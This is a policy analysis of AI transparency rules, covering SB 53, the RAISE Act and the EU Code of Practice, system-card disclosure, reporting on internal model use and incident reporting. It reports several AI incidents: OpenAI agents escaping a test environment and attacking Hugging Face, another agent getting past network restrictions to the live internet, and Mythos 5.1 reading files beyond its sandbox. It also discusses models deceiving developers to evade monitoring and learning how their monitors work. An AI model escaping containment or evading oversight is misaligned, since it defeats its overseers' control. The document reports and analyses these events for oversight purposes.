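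The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

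California did sue OpenAI later in the year, over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed the suit on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

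The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to accusing it of breaking a published framework. But an internal policy may never have been public, and the caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* had reported in August that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The state has not yet proved its allegations. Stelling and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, and neither dispute has settled the question.

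## Reporting what tests found about a released model

A company makes promises in its safety framework, and outsiders can judge it by whether it keeps them. Its model report states what its tests found, which can be wrong even if the company has kept every promise. Stelling and colleagues say a framework should pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection, so that a model above a certain level of danger must have a matching level of protection. The company then reports both measurements in the model report. If it publishes only one, outsiders can't tell whether it followed its own rule.

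### How to judge a test result

Readers can learn little from a score unless they know which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a group that studies biological threats, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. The model is protected both by its own training to refuse dangerous requests and by separate filters around it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the filters off rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening, while every variant with full protection refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. If only fully protected variants had been tested, OpenAI could truthfully have reported perfect refusals even though the model's refusal training barely worked.

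Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out an ability. A model may fail because it can't do the task, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or faulty tools. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on two difficult scientific scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had significant trouble with the tools and software around the model, so someone with a better set-up might get better results.

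In the same exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These answers are guesses, so a comparison group working without the model would be better evidence.

Finally, readers need to know what the company decided after the tests and what result would have changed that decision. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, agreed, but wanted to know how high a score would have reached it. Without that number, readers can compare scores from one model to the next but cannot predict the decision, and a company that chooses its cut-off after seeing a score can always set it above that score.

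### What developers must report at release

In 2025, companies released several major models without publishing safety documentation at the same time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March as an experimental model and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because the company did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

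Under the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, a frontier developer must now publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Calling a release experimental probably would not exempt it, since the law exempts only models shared mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI's reason for skipping a report could still apply to a model below the compute threshold.

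Every frontier developer's report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the types of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

These disclosures don't cover danger, but large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They don't have to publish the outside evaluators' conclusions, and the law doesn't explicitly require them to report the version tested, the effort testers made or the uncertainty of the results. A system card can serve as the report.

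The EU Code of Practice demands much more, but the full report goes only to the AI Office. Besides the test results and random samples of the model's answers, a signatory has to provide:

- a description of the model, how it was developed, how people are expected to use it, and how the versions on offer differ in their risks and safeguards;
- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
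- an account of the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a reason for not having used any.

These items cover nearly everything a reader needs to judge a result. The requirement to say when the justification would fail is especially useful because it commits the developer to an answer before a failure occurs.

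The Code's model documentation form applies to signatories' general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Companies that build products on a model receive the parts they need, such as its inputs and outputs, licence, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the type and origin of its training data. The AI Office and national authorities can request further details, including how the developer trained the model and how much computing power and energy it used. The form does not cover tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing what they put in it.

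### The Claude Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. The two products share the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. Most of California's items are easy to find:

| SB 53 item | What Anthropic disclosed | Assessment |
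|---|---|---|
| Website and contact | Its website and a link to its support page | Met |
| Release date | A date on the cover | Met, if readers take it as the release date |
| Languages | The model is "multilingual", and quality varies by language | Thin |
| Types of output | Text only | Met |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; work by vetted users for Mythos | Thin |
| Restrictions | A link to its usage policy, and the kinds of task Fable blocks | Met |
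| Risk assessments and results | Conclusions on weapons, automated AI research and the model's own misbehaviour | Met |
| Outside evaluators | Most tests were in-house; outsiders including the evaluation group METR also tested the model | Met |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards for the release, and an update to its latest risk report | Met |

The two sparse entries hardly matter for catastrophic risk, but they suggest that a couple of vague sentences may be enough to comply.

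Nobody outside the AI Office can check Anthropic's full European report, but the public card overlaps with it. In the card, Anthropic identifies the versions it tested, gives its conclusions on the main risks and links to the principles it wants the model to follow. The card overlaps less with the documentation form. Anthropic names its European provider, its web crawler and the general sources of its training data, but calls the data a "proprietary mix" and gives no quantities. The card's contents page lists no section on training compute or energy.

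Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model's own bad behaviour) from "very low" to "low". It reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

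In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but in the explanation of its tests, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". This makes the results harder to interpret, because a reader who wants to know what protections were on during a Mythos test has to look for details in the section on that test.

The other is a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns. A variant without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair criticisms, and Anthropic was right to publish the score. But if a high score on this test does not count as a warning, a low score would not have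 been very reassuring either. Developers should decide before a test what they will do if the result is inconclusive.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how open the industry is by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14 each.

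The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, which looks like a rise followed by a collapse. But the three editions did not measure the same thing:

| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Material already public | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | Original 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the team's own research on six | Revised 100 | 40.69 |

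In 2024, Bommasani and his team asked companies to submit standard reports against the indicators. Companies could include facts they had never published, and each did so for 16.6 indicators on average. These new disclosures account for much of the 21-point rise. In 2025, the team merged some indicators, made others more specific and added new ones, for instance on how companies acquire data. It also included Chinese companies for the first time, and had to research six companies itself, including the three that scored lowest. The 17-point drop between these two editions therefore does not measure how much information companies stopped publishing.

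Some of the decline is probably real. Scores fell by 29 points at Meta, 37 at Mistral and 14 at OpenAI, but by only 2 to 6 at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. The revised indicators affect these figures too, so better evidence comes from facts that a company stopped disclosing. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its model. In 2025 it did not, which no change in the scoring can explain. Comparing only the indicators that stayed the same would show how common such cases are.

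Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. A likely reason is that business customers have their own lawyers and regulators to satisfy, so they ask for documents before signing a contract, which people who download a chatbot seldom do. But this group has only four members, and the fourth, Amazon, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports and worked with the Index team on them did considerably better, so some of the gap may reflect how much effort each company put into the Index.

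Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. That is plausible, though DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that aren't members, scored in the same range. Alternatively, the leading developers may score alike because they have similar secrets to protect. Companies generally disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Disclosing training data can expose a company to copyright lawsuits, and disclosing computing power can help rivals estimate its progress.

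The total score is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Only five indicators are listed under risks and another five under the model's safeguards, while others cover matters like water consumption and the company's organisation chart. A government worried about biological weapons would learn more from a good risk assessment by OpenAI than from IBM's high score of 95. The findings on testing are more relevant to that government. Most companies disclosed some evaluations, but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high test score could partly reflect memorised answers.

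### Whether long reports bury the important findings

The card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of that card, admits that the reviewer skipped parts of it, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next card, focuses on what had changed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tried to skip the large amount of material in OpenAI's card that needs to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect. If people who regularly review these documents don't read them in full, few legislators or journalists will.

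Shortening the reports would be a mistake, however. A virologist needs the details in the biology section and can go straight to it, and if a model later causes harm, the routine pages can help investigators find out what the company knew. It makes more sense to publish a short account along with the long one, so that readers can learn the most important facts quickly. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) begins by reporting that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

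The company chooses what goes into the short version and could leave out an awkward result. A law could require it to include each threshold the model reached or might have reached, the weakest evidence behind the decision to release it, and the changes since the previous model. Listing the changes would save regular readers the most time.

Reports can also change after publication. According to the log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the section on alignment six days after release to explain how its tests related to the model's training and to add that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who read the card only on the first day would have missed this important qualification. The log makes the revision easy to find, whereas many safety frameworks do not make their revisions easy to find. SB 53's section on transparency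 reports has no explicit rule about correcting or dating them, and it should have one.

### Who chooses the tests

An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". Under this approach, a large developer writes the framework that determines which risk assessments it has to summarise, so it can choose tests its model is likely to pass, without hiding any results.

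A developer can also repeat a test and report only the best run. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one in ten dangerous requests, on average, and the developer tests it on 20 requests. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh requests, the chance that at least one run has no harmful answers is 1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^5, or roughly 48%. A developer that published only that run would be reporting a real result, but readers would greatly underestimate how often the model gives harmful answers.

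Leading developers publish some bad news about their models. Anthropic's September system card describes how an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a security flaw to read files beyond its test environment, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model did worse than Claude Opus 5 in its overall audit of misbehaviour. Such disclosures are evidence against the most cynical view of system cards, but they don't show what a company left out, and a few published failures may make readers too confident that they have seen every failure.

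A government could make models easier to compare by requiring every developer to run the same tests. Comparisons are unreliable now because different companies may have used different methods. Anthropic, for example, generally takes its figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards. But fixed tests become outdated quickly, as the saturated influence test shows, and developers can train their models to do well on them. A small common set that officials revise every few months would be better than a permanent list.

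For the remaining tests, developers could still make their own choices if they had to disclose them. Each report would list every safety test the company ran on the model, including abandoned tests, and how many times it ran each one. It would also explain why any test in the previous model's report was missing. A company may have a good reason to drop a test, such as every new model getting full marks, and it can state that in one sentence. The list would reveal little to an attacker if it left out the test questions, and it would give the AI Office or a Californian investigator something definite to compare with the company's records.

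## Reporting on models used inside the company

California's transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, which may be months after its staff started using it. In the meantime, the model can write the company's code, run experiments and help train its successor. A company may also hold a model back. In November 2026, a British MP asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Such a pause doesn't necessarily stop a company's staff from using the model.

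### What outsiders miss before release

A model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let the model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which no customer could do. If a product misbehaves, customers complain and researchers investigate, but nobody outside the company can notice a problem with an internal model. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits and hacked another company before outsiders heard about them.

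Internal models also affect later products. A model with a hidden flaw could insert weaknesses into code or spoil the training data of its successor. The successor's model report might describe careful tests of the finished model but omit how much of the development work an earlier model did.

Companies know who their internal users are, so there is much less danger of a stranger asking the model for weapons advice. The main worries are that the model will act against its developer's wishes, that somebody will steal it, and that an insider will misuse it.

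### What California and the EU require

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the California Office of Emergency Services' page on how to report. The law does not define "reasonable", so a company could try to argue for a much longer interval.

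The public will not see these summaries. The Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the annual public report that starts in 2027 covers only incidents. The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the Office to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, so the Office could legally leave a summary unread. Another clause allows officials to send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention the summaries.

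New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical. The EU Code of Practice is more specific about what companies must report. A signatory's model report has to describe how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But the report is required when the signatory places the model on the market, so for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the safety framework.

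Kwon and Casper see a possible way around this. The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. On that reading, a full report might be due for an internal model too. But the argument is untested, and a company that uses a model only in its San Francisco offices could reply that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

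### The gaps in these rules

Kwon and Casper, who examined the laws as they stood in January 2026, describe three weaknesses, one of which is unclear scope. In both states, a developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. California's periodic summaries do not depend on this word because they cover any assessment, but the developer largely decides how many assessments it carries out.

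The rules also assume that a model stays much the same between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and gives new tasks every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though the company judged each change too small to report. Released products change less often because customers want stable versions.

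Officials still depend on the company for nearly everything they know. They receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. A power to demand more information helps only if they know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would have let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have had to learn that a company had a powerful model. New York's register of large developers solves part of this problem, but it does not list their internal models.

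Lawmakers could extend the register without much extra work. A large developer could file a one-page notice when, for example, an internal model is first allowed to change training code or more than a hundred employees start using it. The notice would give the date, what the model can access and who is responsible for it, so officials would know which model to ask about.

### A list of questions for developers

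The laws also don't specify what a good report on internal use would contain. Charnock and colleagues proposed an answer in 2026. They define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" within a developer, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Examples are AI research, generating training data, testing models and maintaining the systems that run them.

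Kwon and Casper's definition covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use. The broader definition seems better for disclosure, because a model continues to affect its successors after customers get access to it. But the broader definition probably covers most of a frontier developer's recent models, so reports could become long. Charnock and colleagues treat unreleased models as a separate but overlapping problem. If someone stole an unreleased model, outsiders might know little about what the thief could do with it.

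Their questions fall into four categories, with one example of each below.

| Category | Sample question | Benefit of an answer | Risk | Suggested disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on public tests of AI research skills? | Outsiders can spot a sudden jump in ability | The tests are costly and hard to run reliably | Scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner |
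| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Regulators can see where errors or sabotage might slip through | The answer may reveal working methods or attract criticism | A general public summary, with details for trusted recipients |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Outsiders can judge the safeguards and suggest improvements | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade them | A public account without sensitive details; full documents through secure channels |
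| Governance | Which uses of internal models does the company forbid? | Outsiders can check whether it has considered dangers such as a model altering its own weights | Rivals may point to a company's weak rules to excuse their own | A high-level public summary, with details for regulators and reviewers |

The usage question is the most valuable of these because its answer includes a number that a regulator can follow from one quarter to the next. But that number doesn't measure how careful the reviews are. A company could report that humans review 95% of changes when its reviewers spend ten seconds on each, and a rival that reviews 40% might be more careful. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask how changes are reviewed, and suggest that later versions could count the defects that reviewers find. They think the answer to the usage question may belong in private reports to regulators.

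Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model could learn about its own safeguards from a detailed public description of the system that monitors it. There is good evidence that private scrutiny helps. David Rein, who works for the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He had access that no reader of a public summary would have, so his findings support sharing details with trusted recipients more than making those details public.

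Companies already answer some of the other questions. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, so readers can at least debate whether that was enough time.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular, separate report to an extra section in each system card, because a card would probably cover only the work that led to that model. The report would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changed significantly. For companies reluctant to cover the full list, the researchers give priority to the human review question and three others: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, and what safeguards are in place.

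Charnock and colleagues did not test the effects of their proposal, such as how much staff time it would take or whether regulators would make better decisions with the answers. They argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a record that people can hold against them. That seems too optimistic, because a false claim about an internal model may never be discovered unless an outsider can examine the model or an employee reports it.

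### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

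On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

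Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have thought that progress was hardly accelerating.

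The result also matters for how often developers should report. At 1.9 times the old rate, three months bring as much progress as 5.7 months used to. California's legislators chose a quarterly schedule in September 2025, so each summary, at least at Anthropic, now has to cover nearly twice as much change as the legislators could have expected.

The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Choosing between these explanations would require more evidence, much of which is secret.

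### Whether Anthropic was right to redact the evidence

Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

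This is a serious reason, because details of what makes AI research faster could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. Anthropic also would probably not have shown METR its training data and forecasts if METR had been free to publish them, and the public would then have had no independent estimate. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them for these reasons.

However, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts' opinions would be especially useful in such a case, but those experts would need to see the evidence. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which gives the company a motive to remove more than safety requires.

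An earlier report gives some reason for suspicion. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less confident in the version that METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

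The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The sentence about exceeding a factor of two should have been in the public version, because it showed how unsure Anthropic was about its own threshold and a competitor could learn almost nothing useful from it.

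Redactions also don't account for everything readers miss. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Anthropic's February risk report, which had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

The dispute reached the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He acknowledged the case against publication but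 pointed out that it did not rule out confidential disclosure, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what rivals could learn, and they would learn nothing from a file that stayed confidential. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, and MPs may not be the best people to interpret training data, but those are reasons to choose a different reader, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests Anthropic's models. Its specialists could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's estimate.

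Anthropic's own policy proposals strengthen the case for sharing. White's letter mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A government could enforce such a limit only if it knew how fast companies were progressing, which would require the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld. The summaries that California receives may not include that evidence, because a study of research speed does not clearly count as an assessment of catastrophic risk, and even if it does, the state would get only a summary of it.

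### What investors learn

Anthropic has also disclosed information about its internal progress to investors. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must make public before it first sells shares on the stock market. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based this decision on what it had observed from current models.

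The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one, so Anthropic did not have to settle which was true. But the distinction matters when assessing the present danger. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to announce that an internal model has crossed a threshold. The developer might mention it in a confidential summary, and the public might learn of it when the model is released. Under securities law, by contrast, a company selling shares must publish the facts a reasonable investor would consider important, and buyers can sue over false statements or serious omissions. Damages in such cases can far exceed SB 53's penalties.

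Investors also learn about a company's motives and who controls it, which safety reports may barely mention. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. This helps readers judge how readily the company would slow down. According to the filing, a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors, while a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements affect who could overrule a decision to stop using a dangerous model.

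Investor disclosure is still a poor substitute for safety reporting. It covers what could affect share value, and a danger to the public may not affect a large company's finances until after something goes wrong. A conglomerate with a small AI division might have little to report about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, does not vouch for the accuracy of a filing. A developer that sells no securities to the public has no such filing to make.

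Companies also have reason to mention every conceivable risk, since an omission could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic spent 90 pages of its SEC filing on risks, including "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI mostly as a routine problem.

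Safety law could adopt the most useful part of this system by requiring a prompt public notice whenever an internal model reaches a threshold in the developer's framework. In the notice, the developer could give the threshold, the date, whether it has observed the ability or only expects it, and what it will do next. It would not need to reveal how it built the model, and Anthropic's filing shows that a developer can publish most of this information without doing so.

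## Reporting incidents

Developers can plan ahead for a model report or a quarterly summary, but an incident report is due when something has gone wrong, often before the company understands what happened. Companies also have more reason to avoid incident reports than any other disclosure. How much a government learns therefore depends heavily on which events the law requires companies to report.

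### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event that causes harm, such as an AI agent in a training run getting onto the internet and deleting a hospital's records. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm but for luck, such as the agent reaching the hospital's network when staff happened to have disconnected the database that morning. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an unguarded route from the training environment to the internet that no model has used yet.

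The unguarded route is the underlying problem in all three cases, and a regulator could learn about it from any of them. But if the law covered only incidents, the regulator would not hear about it until patients had suffered.

California's law comes close to this. In the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, a critical safety incident is any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
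- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same four definitions, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, none of the three laws would require the developer to report it unless someone was hurt. Only the definition covering deception requires no harm. In recommendations published alongside *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a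 legal research group, objects that developers cannot judge with confidence whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925 on LegiScan) uses the same four triggers but drops the words about death and injury. As introduced in July, it would require a report of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, so three of its four triggers can be met without any harm.

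A less prominent bill goes further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would cover a model's attempts to evade oversight and some hazards, such as a model's ability to help people make biological weapons. It defines a near miss as an event in which serious harm was reasonably likely but something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as a user's incompetence or luck.

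### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Where life is in danger | Recipient | First yearly summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services | January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General | January 2029 |
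| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None |
| FRONTIER bill (July text) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | January 2028 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Faster, on terms the Commerce Secretary would set | Commerce Secretary | None |

Under the American laws, 24-hour reports go to whichever authority can respond, such as the police, so the office that normally receives incident reports may learn of these incidents later.

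Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Deaths probably have a longer deadline than breaches because a breach or a power failure can still spread, while it may take longer to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

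When the reporting period starts matters nearly as much as how long it lasts. California's fifteen days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that investigates slowly might argue that it hasn't discovered anything yet. Illinois starts the period when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which is harder to postpone. New York's 72 hours run from either a reasonable belief or a "determination", and the law does not specify which applies if the determination comes a week after the belief. The new office should settle this before the law takes effect in January.

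The state laws require very little information. A report to California contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to identify the cause or explain what it has done to prevent a recurrence. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

Under the EU Code, a developer also has to describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

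A short first report is sensible, since three days is too little time to understand an incident, but the state laws make the mistake of requiring only that report. New York can correct this without a new law, because the New York State Senate's text lets the office consider further reporting rules, including rules on information after an incident. The FRONTIER bill would give the Under Secretary a similar power.

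The public would learn much less than officials. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and their yearly summaries will contain only anonymised information. There are so few frontier developers that officials may find it hard to describe any incident without identifying the company. If no event in 2026 met the definition, California's first summary will have no incidents to describe, even though the year was eventful.

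### OpenAI's internet-access incident

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. It was working on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI wrote that its safety case (its written argument that the run was safe) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. Three weeks later, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

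OpenAI described all this publicly within about a week. It's less clear that any law would have made it tell a government.

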